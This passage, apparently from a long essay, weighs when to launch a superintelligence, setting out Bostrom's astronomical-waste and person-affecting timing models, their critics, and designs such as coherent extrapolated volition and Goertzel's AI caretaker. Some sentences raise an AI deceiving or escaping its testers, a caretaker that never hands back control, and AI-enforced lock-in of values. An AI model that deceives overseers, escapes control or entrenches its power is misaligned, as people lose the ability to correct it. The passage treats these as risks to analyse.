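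Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result requires every influence on risk to speed up together, vaccines along with pathogens. They also treat the risk of developing a technology separately from the risk of living with it. If an experiment is equally dangerous whenever it is done, doing it sooner does not change the risk. Launching a superintelligence looks more like a dangerous experiment than a dangerous period, and people who want to wait believe it would be less dangerous later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a good reason to keep the number of years of exposure low, but the break-even rule already accounts for those years through *h*.

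A general speed-up may not be a gain. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) argues that the value of moving all of civilization's progress forward by a year depends on what ends humanity. If the end falls on a fixed date, say because the sun burns out, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the much higher final one. If the end comes from something humanity develops, it also arrives a year sooner, and the only lasting effect is the loss of one year of life as it is now.

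The waste argument assumes that opportunities are lost on a fixed schedule. Galaxies recede whatever anyone does, so a civilization that starts earlier can reach more of them. But a civilization that will destroy itself at a certain stage of development gains nothing by reaching that stage early.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom takes an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² lives of ordinary length and gives it a 1 percent chance of being right. On that assumption, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Many people find this hard to accept, and critics call such reasoning fanatical because a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can outweigh any certain good.

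The objection is strong against someone who would let people die of malaria today to raise the chance of success by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. It is weaker against the comparison between launching now and launching later, because *V* appears on both sides and cancels. The chances need not be tiny either. If waiting raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 percent, a person can prefer it without being fanatical. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a related point by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to consider humanity's survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely.

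A person who ignores tiny probabilities should still drop the most extreme form of Bostrom's conclusion, that even the slightest effect on the chance of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. An increase of three parts in 100 million in that chance is too small for anyone to detect or plan around. But dropping that claim does little to strengthen the case for speed, because the fraction lost to a 30-year delay is equally small.

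Leaving out the cosmic totals weakens the case for speed more than the case for safety. Bostrom also estimated the future lives possible on Earth alone at about 10¹⁶, assuming a billion people at a time for a billion years. On that estimate, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is still worth 100 million lives, while the galaxies that recede out of reach during a delay no longer count as a loss.

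### What if the danger never passes?

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, accepts expected-value reasoning but argues that the future is worth less than the waste argument assumes. Suppose humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century. The future is then worth only four times as much as a single century, because people who survive one disaster will probably meet another soon. Halving the risk in this century is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1.

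Growth in the value of each century helps only a little. If that value rises with the square of time, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth about 4.5 times the value of the present century. Expansion through space might make value rise with the cube of time, and the same method then gives about 60 times, which is large but not astronomical.

Reducing a high present risk has astronomical value only if the danger is temporary. In Thorstad's calculations, if the 20 percent risk lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01 percent, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. If the risk lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of a century. He compares the two cases to a person with a 20 percent daily chance of dying, either for a weekend or for a year. For the weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. Someone facing a year of that risk will almost certainly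 die, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. People usually think present risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still. He objects that an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work attributes the risk to consumption, while most pessimists attribute it to technology. He also objects that countries spend too little on safety because the benefits go to everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their revised model survives his criticism.

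Thorstad sets aside in a footnote the possibility that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period. That possibility matters most here, because a Friendly AI able to prevent wars and pandemics would be the most plausible way to lower risk and keep it low. Even a one-in-ten chance of his 160-century case makes the cut in risk worth about 16 centuries in expectation.

If he is right, speed and safety both become less valuable relative to ordinary good works in the present, because the future that either would secure is smaller. The choice between them changes less, because a shorter future reduces the value of both an early and a late launch, and the break-even rule still holds. But *h* does change. If a 20 percent risk per century came entirely from causes other than AI, a 30-year wait would have to raise the chance of success by about 7 percent in relative terms to break even, which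 shifts the balance modestly towards speed.

### Discounting later lives

Many economists give less weight to benefits the later they arrive. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a life 10,000 years from now would be worth less than one part in 10⁴³ of a life today. The settled region can grow only with the cube of time, too slowly to offset this exponential discounting, so distant galaxies would add almost nothing to the total and the stakes would no longer be astronomical.

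Discounting therefore weakens both cases, but the case for safety more. The discount rate is added to *h* and *w* on the right-hand side of the rule. With a discount rate of 1 percent a year and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a 30-year wait has to raise the chance of success from 50 to nearly 70 percent to be worthwhile. This figure somewhat overstates the case for speed, because a failed launch also destroys the next few decades of ordinary life, which count for relatively more when later centuries are discounted.

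One sound reason to discount later benefits is that humanity may not be around to enjoy them, but this is the same background risk, so adding it to *h* would count it twice. Discounting a life merely because it comes later is harder to defend, and utilitarians commonly reject it. Bostrom concedes that they may have to compromise on this if our actions could affect infinitely many people, and he thinks his conclusion holds even with some discounting. According to Forethought, a case for progress based only on impatience would rob the future to benefit the present.

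### Ignorance of long-run effects

Perhaps nobody can tell what an action today will do over millions of years. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on total existential risk than for the lives saved, and that this indirect effect could be good or bad.

This is a serious problem for the case for speed. If Forethought's analysis is right, nobody knows whether bringing all progress forward by a year does good or harm, because that depends on what eventually ends humanity. Safety efforts can also backfire. Thorstad notes that prominent writers on existential risk, including Ord, oppose research into deflecting asteroids because people could use the same technology to steer one towards Earth.

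Extinction is an unusual case, however, because its main effect doesn't fade or become harder to predict, as most other consequences of present choices do. If humanity dies out this century, there will almost certainly be no human descendants in a million years. Bostrom assumes that such descendants would have good lives, but this is uncertain. If their lives would be bad on balance, it would be a mistake to bring them about sooner or to make them more likely, so doubt about this assumption weakens the case for both speed and safety.

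## What changes if only people now alive count?

On the person-affecting view, delay matters mainly because people now alive die while they wait. In the fourth section of his 2003 paper, Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian, unlike a total utilitarian, has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

### Old age against catastrophe

If only people now alive count, the priority of preventing extinction depends on whether any of them could live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. If none could, extinction would take 40 years from the average person, a loss Bostrom put in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important but wouldn't override everything else, and philanthropists would have to work out where they could do the most good.

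Some people alive today might survive that long if medicine learns to halt ageing. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 percent, given how often technological forecasts have been wrong. The value of a 1 percent chance depends on what one person could do with a share of the cosmos. Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, which suggests that extra wealth soon stops helping. But future technology might convert resources into greater mental powers and billions of years of subjective life, and it is not obvious that the benefit of those would level off. If it doesn't, even a small chance of them could outweigh the rest of a person's prospects.

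If only people now alive count, speed matters in its own right. Extinction would end their chance of benefiting from future medicine, but so would dying at eighty, ten years before a cure. "Astronomical Waste" (2003) doesn't estimate how much risk a faster arrival of that medicine would justify.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom's 2026 working paper estimates a much smaller gain in lifespan than billions of years. Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, he estimates that the average person has 40 years left, roughly the difference between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400 a year, so the average person would live another 1,400 years.

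If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. A 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 people already have. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6 percent.

The threshold depends mostly on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life were also twice as good.

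The probability *x* covers only extinction. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, in which case the tolerable chance of misalignment is higher still. But readers of the forum version noted that a misaligned or misused AI might keep people alive in permanent servitude. The model omits this danger because it includes no outcome worse than death.

### How long is it worth waiting?

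People can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom models this choice with four quantities:

- *m*₀ = 1/40, the yearly death rate before the launch
- *m*₁ = 1/1,400, the yearly death rate after a successful launch
- *p*₀, the chance that a launch today would kill everyone
- *r*, the rate at which research reduces that chance (if it removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln 0.95, or about 0.051)

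After *t* years, the risk has fallen to *p*₀e^(−*rt*), and a fraction e^(−*m*₀*t*) of today's people are still alive. The average person's remaining life is then

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *m*₁

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive for it, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives

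Best launch time = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

If research removes 5 percent of the risk each year, (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁) is about 3.14. At a starting risk of 20 percent, the expression in brackets is 0.63, so it is best not to wait. At 50 percent it is 1.57, and the best wait is about 9 years. At 95 percent it is 2.98, and the best wait is about 21 years.

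The formula implies that people should launch once the risk that everyone dies is at or below a fixed threshold, in this case about 32 percent. Someone who starts at a 95 percent risk waits longer than someone who starts at 50 percent, but both launch at the same risk. For the person who starts at 50 percent, the wait is nine years and raises life expectancy from 700 years to 774. Waiting 50 years would bring the risk below 4 percent, but life expectancy would be only 414 years, because 71 percent of today's people would have died before the launch.

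In the earlier example, where the risk started at 50 percent and research removed 10 percent of it each year, the best launch date on the total view was almost 40 years away, with a 1 percent chance of failure. If only people now alive count, and Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent replaces the background risk, the best date is about 9 years away, with a 19 percent chance of failure. As a share of what is at stake, the loss from a year of deaths among existing people is about 75 million times the loss from a year of burning stars and receding galaxies on the total view.

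The length of life people expect after the launch matters much less. Bostrom chose 1,400 years, but even an infinite lifespan shortens the nine-year wait in the 5 percent example by only about seven months. People who expect a very long life after the launch have more reason to hurry, but also more reason to make sure the launch succeeds, and these reasons nearly cancel out. This contradicts some readers' suspicion that the results depended on choosing 1,400 years, and that a million would have favoured launching at once in nearly every case.

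### Why slow and fast progress both shorten the wait

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If research removes 1 percent of that risk each year, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50 to 50.5 percent, a proportional gain of 1 percent. Over the same year, 2.5 percent of people die, so waiting loses more than it gains. If research removes half the risk each year, waiting is well worth it at first, but after a little under four years the risk is down to about 3 percent, which leaves little to remove.

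The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. At a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is under ten years at any steady rate of progress. At 95 percent, the longest is about 32 years, when research removes a little under 1 percent of the risk each year. In the model, never launching is best only when the starting risk is above 97 percent and research barely reduces it.

These waits are probably too short, even if the model's other assumptions hold, because it applies the same death rate to everyone from the first year. At a rate of 2.5 percent, about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in that year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 1 percent. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it should stay near 1 percent for the next decade or two. At that rate, the nine-year wait in the 10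 percent example becomes about 17 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 to 8 percent.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications, each on top of the last. The table shows how each one changes how long it is best to wait, for two starting levels of risk, when research removes 1 or 10 percent of the remaining risk each year.

| What the model counts | 1% a year, 50% risk | 1% a year, 95% risk | 10% a year, 50% risk | 10% a year, 95% risk |
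|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch now | 31 years | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 29 years | 93 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Adding life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 44 years | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Adding risk aversion | 4.4 years | 46 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. That is apparently a misprint, since the formula gives 31.)

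The discount rate stands for pure impatience. At 3 percent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth 18. The highest risk of failure at which launching now is better than never launching therefore drops from 97 to 44 percent. Discounting favours caution here, whereas it favoured speed on the total view, because the ordinary decades that people would lose in a failed launch become a large part of what they stand to lose.

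If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises back to 72 percent. But with the same discount rate and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, even infinitely good lives wouldn't justify launching immediately rather than waiting if the risk is above 34 percent, because people would want a better chance of reaching them. If the improvement is large enough, impatience favours an earlier launch rather than a later one, because people want the better life soon.

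The last row allows for people who dislike gambling with their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. A 1,400-year life is then worth about 14 lives of 40 years instead of 35.

Bostrom concludes that none of these changes overturns his basic result that long waits are rarely worthwhile. This is true in the right half of the table, where the best wait hardly changes. In the left half, with a 50 percent starting risk, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to four years. Someone who expects slow progress in safety research therefore gets little guidance from the model until they decide how impatient they are and how good the later life would be.

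For someone who expects slow progress and near-certain failure, the framework favors a long wait. At a starting risk of 99 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, its four versions give waits of about 36, 97, 48 and 50 years. So people as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the framework and still want a halt lasting decades. At least where existing people are concerned, their disagreement with Bostrom would then be mainly about the odds.

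### Who gains from an early launch?

An average over everyone now alive hides large conflicts of interest. An 80-year-old could die during a ten-year wait that a 20-year-old would almost certainly survive. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and many of them won't live long enough to see the odds improve.

A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, so prioritarian versions of the calculation favour earlier dates. Bostrom argues that this applies to poor countries too. Their populations are young, and young people can wait longer, but people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. The difference is much smaller than the difference in life expectancy at birth.

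By contrast, the best launch date would be much later on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond that adds little. The old would then have little to gain from a launch, and the young would have a great deal to lose.

Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people who hold it picture old age as it is now, with its pain and loneliness, rather than old age in restored health. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it also implies that excellent health would make a year at most about 9 percent better for most of those patients. The doubling in Bostrom's models would have to come largely from something other than health.

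In his account, people's concern for their families changes little, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The simple model assumes that people could launch a superintelligence today and that safety research proceeds at a constant pace. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a model with two phases. The first phase lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the second is a deliberate pause between having the system and deploying it widely. He doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence.

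During the first phase, researchers can study only the system's predecessors. Once they have the system, they can probe it, test it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes that progress will be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, slower for several years and very slow after that. Under this schedule, the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years.

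In many of his scenarios, it is also worth getting through the first phase faster and leaving more of the delay for the end, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This makes sense if people can accept only a limited total delay and a year of research on the finished system achieves more than a year of research on its predecessors.

Changes in the death rate would alter the length of the pause. Waiting would be more dangerous if systems just short of AGI spread biological weapons or helped start a major war, as they might. Effective anti-ageing medicine would make waiting safer. Bostrom calculates that if people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would harm them less than a ten-year wait does now.

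He also considers a version with safety tests, in which the new system's starting risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of a failed test equals the risk at that moment. A system with a 95 percent chance of killing everyone will fail repeatedly, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they don't. For most starting risks, this leads to a launch within a year or two.

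The advice to hurry through the first phase depends on the burst of progress that Bostrom assumes at the start of the second. He gives sensible reasons to expect one but no data on its size. The model also places all the danger from the new system at the moment of launch. If a system capable of speeding up safety research could also deceive its testers or escape from them, the most productive months would be dangerous too, and there would be less reason to hurry toward them.

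### Would people accept the bargain?

Bostrom's paper leaves out the impersonal perspective and what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, digital minds with moral status and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He adds that nobody controls when superintelligence arrives and that a pause could fail in many ways, from secret projects to a permanent ban. For these reasons, he says, the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

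Critics don't think this is enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the passage about perspectives a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom answer charges of recklessness by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Haggstrom considers this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this half of the analysis first and putting off the other half, which may never appear.

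The charge is partly fair. Bostrom states the assumption in the paper's subtitle ("Mundane Considerations for Existing People") and again in its opening pages, so a careful reader should notice it. But he also writes, without repeating the condition, that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. In the forum discussion, he said the person-affecting stance was not the one he would endorse all things considered. He described it as a possible component of a more complex view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament", where several moral theories share the decision. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper to support acceleration, he agreed this was plausible.

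Haggstrom's second objection is that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. He suggests that an ordinary person wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years, let alone 20 or 95 percent, and that many would think the question mad. He also cares about future generations, but Bostrom's section on concern for others covers only people who are already alive.

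Readers on the forum made the same point with other examples, such as wanting the world not to end or wanting to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom accepted that people have such preferences. He thought AI might help with understanding by giving better explanations, and that the wish for the world to continue belonged in the impersonal analysis he had postponed. The second answer is weak, because if a woman alive today wants humanity to outlive her, extinction frustrates her desire, and a person-affecting view that gives weight to desires has to count that.

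People disagree about how strong that desire is. One reader cited falling birth rates and the neglect of climate change as evidence that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. Bostrom likewise thought that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction so long as everyone now alive is happy, and that hardly any politician would take the second view. The critic is right about the models, which give humanity's survival no value beyond the lifespans of present people.

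Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he would ask for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom gave a partial answer to a similar complaint on the forum. He said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the risks can inform that decision whoever makes it. The paper therefore needn't settle who decides. But the surgical analogy is weak here, because a single launch would affect eight billion people, including those who had refused.

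### Killing most people so that a few live longer

Another objection starts from Bostrom's footnote saying that the probability of doom can stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. If a machine were certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and give the remaining 3 percent another 1,400 years each, average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. Using the machine would therefore be an improvement by the first model's standard, but almost everyone would call it an atrocity.

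A machine with a 97 percent chance of killing everybody kills as many people on average as one that is certain to kill 97 percent of them. The machine that might kill everybody is arguably worse, because it will probably leave nobody, while the other would leave about 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the first model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the consequences are the same. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance also still produces very unequal outcomes, which some people consider bad in itself.

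These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they don't justify using average life-years to decide what to do. The reader who raised the objection noted that it also applies to the later models, with smaller numbers. In the 5 percent example, the best launch carries a 32 percent risk, and killing a third of humanity to give the rest very long lives would still be monstrous. Someone who defends the gamble but condemns the killing needs a further principle, about fairness or the difference between killing and risking death, and that principle might also limit the gamble.

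A related complaint is that the reasoning would have applied in any century. Suppose people in 1500 had believed that some experiment had a 3 percent chance of giving them 1,400 years of life and would otherwise kill everyone. By the life-expectancy test, they should have gone ahead, and humanity would very likely have died out.

Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only escape from ageing. Bostrom shows how a lower death rate would lengthen the wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to lower it without superintelligence. Several readers also raised cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it works, dying during the wait might not be final. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a later launch. He thought there was at least a decent chance that existing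 methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them, and research on ageing has been slow.

The person-affecting answer also changes a lot if people care even slightly about those who come later. One reader considered what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 50 percent starting risk and 5 percent progress a year, life expectancy would fall from 774 years to about 697, but the wait would increase from 9 years to about 22 and the chance of extinction would halve, from 32 percent to 16.

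## What should an AI built for the long run do with the universe's resources?

Waiting would do less harm after a Friendly AI is launched than before. Before the launch, each year of delay brings tens of millions of deaths and another year of background risk. Afterward, the AI could cure diseases and guard against catastrophes, so most of the remaining loss from waiting would be unused starlight and galaxies that move out of reach, at most about one part in a billion of the reachable resources each year. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, add that people who expect very long lives have reason to be patient, since they might live to enjoy benefits that arrive late.

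At that rate, 10,000 years of deliberation would lose 0.001 percent of the future. If the AI could start using distant galaxies at once, it might be guided by values that capture only 50 percent of the galaxies' potential value. Waiting would still be better if deliberation raised that share to just over 50.0005 percent. If rival civilizations were close by, the loss would be seven parts in a billion a year, and the share would have to reach 50.0035 percent.

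Waste is therefore a useful test of designs, provided designers count every way of losing value, not only delay. The table applies this test to five designs.

| Design | What it does with distant resources | Loss from delay | How it could lose far more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | Uses them at once, by today's standards | None | The standards are wrong and nobody can change them |
| Extrapolated volition | Uses them as it predicts humanity would want after reflection | Almost none | The prediction is wrong |
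| Caretaker | Leaves them alone while people decide | 0.001 percent over 10,000 years | It never hands over control |
| Early securing | Claims them, then waits for a decision | Less than 0.001 percent over 10,000 years | The first division of them becomes permanent |
| Modest goals | Uses a small share | None, if the rest has no value | The rest did have value, and stays unused for good |

### How a mistake could last

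The original waste argument compares delay with extinction, but all five designs could keep humanity alive and still lead to futures of very different worth. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead 2013) revises the argument to cover such differences. It distinguishes speeding up development from changing its trajectory, meaning how the future unfolds over the long run. Thomas Edison sped up development by inventing the light bulb, which somebody else would otherwise have invented a little later. The writing of the US Constitution changed the trajectory, because a different group of men would have written a different one and constitutions are hard to change. Beckstead argues that improving the trajectory matters most, and that preventing extinction is one of many ways to do that.

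Bostrom replied that anyone can make a principle more certain by weakening it to "do what is best", but that such a principle helps nobody. He added that being permanently stuck in a very poor state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He thought the concept of existential risk works well if futures are mostly either very good or very bad, and that many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best possible course over time. Beckstead agreed that whether they would do so was a key question. If surviving civilizations don't converge on something near the best, the waste argument alone can't show that preventing extinction matters more than other lasting improvements.

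Bostrom's hopeful thought depends on a civilization being free to move towards better values, and an AI with fixed values might prevent that. So even a designer who expects people to converge on better values has a reason to leave room for correction.

In the past, even the harshest regimes changed or fell, because rulers died, successors disagreed and soldiers deserted. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. Software can store a goal exactly, keep many copies and check them against one another for errors, so institutions run by AI might pursue the same aims for millions of years or much longer. Bostrom and colleagues add that automated surveillance and security could keep a regime in power without public or elite support. These arguments show that lock-in is feasible but not that it is likely, since somebody would first have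 to gain control and want to make their goals permanent. But a locked-in error would last as long as the resources do, so the harm it causes can outweigh the loss from any realistic delay.

### How much value could a good future miss?

In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century above 80 percent. But he expects the surviving future to be less than a tenth as good as the best one humanity could feasibly reach. If the figures are exactly 80 percent and a tenth, removing all the remaining catastrophic risk would gain 2 percent of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future ideal would gain 72 percent. Raising the quality of the surviving future from 10 percent to 12.5 percent of the best feasible would gain as much as removing the risk.

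The low figure reflects the idea that one serious flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. For example, people might treat vast numbers of digital minds as property. They might also be wrong about what matters, and fill galaxies with machines that feel constant bliss when knowledge and friendship matter too, or build societies around knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters. Most of the inhabitants might not notice anything wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a model in which a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03, compared with 0.48 for a future in the top tenth of a percent.

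This result depends largely on multiplying the five factors. If they were added instead, the average future would get half of the maximum. Drawing the factors at random also leaves out anyone trying to make the future good. This is deliberate, because the model is meant to estimate how rare very good futures are before considering how well people will steer toward them. It is therefore better evidence against launching an AI with today's values and hoping for the best than against relying on a civilization that keeps looking for its own mistakes.

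Their measure of value also leads to an uncomfortable result. They count a future as worth less than half of the best one if a coin toss between the best one and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. So if their "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, with war gone and nature restored, is worth less than half of the best future, the coin toss is preferable as an outcome, though they say it might still be wrong to choose it. They admit that the claim isn't intuitively obvious, and anyone who finds it absurd has a reason to think that good futures are easier to reach. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value needn't be barren, since our own world with all its harm and pain removed might score that low.

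The exact figure hardly matters for the comparison with delay. If today's values would miss even 1 percent of what is attainable, avoiding that loss would justify waiting around 10 million years.

### Writing the values in now

An AI whose programmers gave it a fixed set of principles could start using the stars' resources immediately, and it would pursue those principles for as long as it ran. Yudkowsky (2004) argues in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that this would be a bad idea even if the programmers succeeded in giving it the principles they chose. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and a list of ten principles would at best capture ten of them. An AI that cared only about people's safety could protect them by taking away their liberty. The list seems complete to the programmers only because people fill its gaps with feelings they already share.

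The deeper problem is that the people writing the list may be wrong, and a longer list wouldn't fix that. Yudkowsky imagines a team of al-Qaeda programmers who have the skill to build a Friendly AI and are sincerely afraid of ruining the future. Telling them to adopt liberal values would be useless. The only advice they might take is to use a general procedure for correcting mistakes they can't see in themselves, and he concludes that everyone else should follow it too.

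This argument only requires the programmers to admit that they might later regret their choice, not that there is a true morality for the procedure to find. It is weaker against a short list of prohibitions, such as a rule that the AI must never torture anyone, because a prohibition rules out a few terrible futures and leaves the others open. A designer could reasonably build in a few prohibitions and still refuse to decide in advance what the galaxies should be used for.

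### Predicting what people would want

Yudkowsky's alternative starts with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity and accounts for far more than one missing fact. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had continued growing up together. It would act only where these wishes agreed. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes this as building a system to discover our goals instead of programming a particular moral theory.

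Yudkowsky lists three things that should make the AI hold back:

- Spread means that it can't predict what a person would want, perhaps because the answer depends on a choice the person hasn't made yet.
- Muddle means that the person's wishes contradict one another. Someone who would refuse a banana if offered one, and complain if not offered one, has a muddled wish.
- Distance means that the predicted wish would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

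The AI should weigh how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our very distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't press cheesecake on everybody, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Where humanity is undecided, the AI should leave the options open. If the whole calculation turns out to be too chaotic, it should shut down safely.

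Within days of writing the plan, Yudkowsky revised part of it so that the first calculation would mainly be used to decide what should replace it, because rules that require compromise are hard to get rid of later. For the same reason, he rejected giving each person an AI that acts only on that person's own volition. Humanity could move from a collective process to an individual one but couldn't easily go back, so programmers who started with the individual one would have only one chance to set the right rules for how people interact and who counts as a person.

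LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* identifies two main problems: the process would be extremely hard to build, and human values may not converge. The second problem might be less serious than it seems. If the AI did leave options open wherever people's predicted wishes diverged, it would behave much like a caretaker, and the only loss would come from delay.

A wrong prediction would be far worse, and people would have trouble recognizing one. A future much better than the present will probably contain something that shocks us, just as the year 2000 would have horrified many Americans from 1800, including some who wanted to abolish slavery. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. But the judge might reject a good future because it was strange, or approve a terrible one because the arguments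 for it were persuasive. Yudkowsky left open whether the design would need such a judge.

The waste argument gives little support to doing the reflection inside a machine. Replacing 10,000 years of human deliberation with a quick calculation saves only 0.001 percent of the future. If using the calculation instead raises the risk of total failure by more than 1 in 100,000, people should do the thinking themselves. The case for extrapolation needs a reason other than speed, such as the danger that a real debate lasting thousands of years would go badly.

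Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, objects that creating anything that decides humanity's fate would be unethical even if it worked perfectly, because people want to determine their own lives. He would rather have an AI raise human intelligence to match its own before each improvement it makes to itself. Yudkowsky would reply that extrapolated volition keeps humanity in charge, and that people could take over by voting directly once they were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. This answers part of the objection, but until then people could still be overruled on the basis of a prediction about their wiser selves that they can't check.

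### A caretaker that only keeps people safe

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine that would decide much less. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and it would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies, help to end disease and involuntary death, and avoid rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would refuse any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

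Goertzel reasons that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that mass destruction will keep getting easier, and that governments are too slow to control it. He also thinks a caretaker would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably stays friendly while it improves itself.

A delay of two hundred years would lose at most two parts in 10 million of the future. If the caretaker also ended disease and ageing, most existing people would live through the wait, which would remove the main harm of delay on the person-affecting view. If the design works, it does well by both measures.

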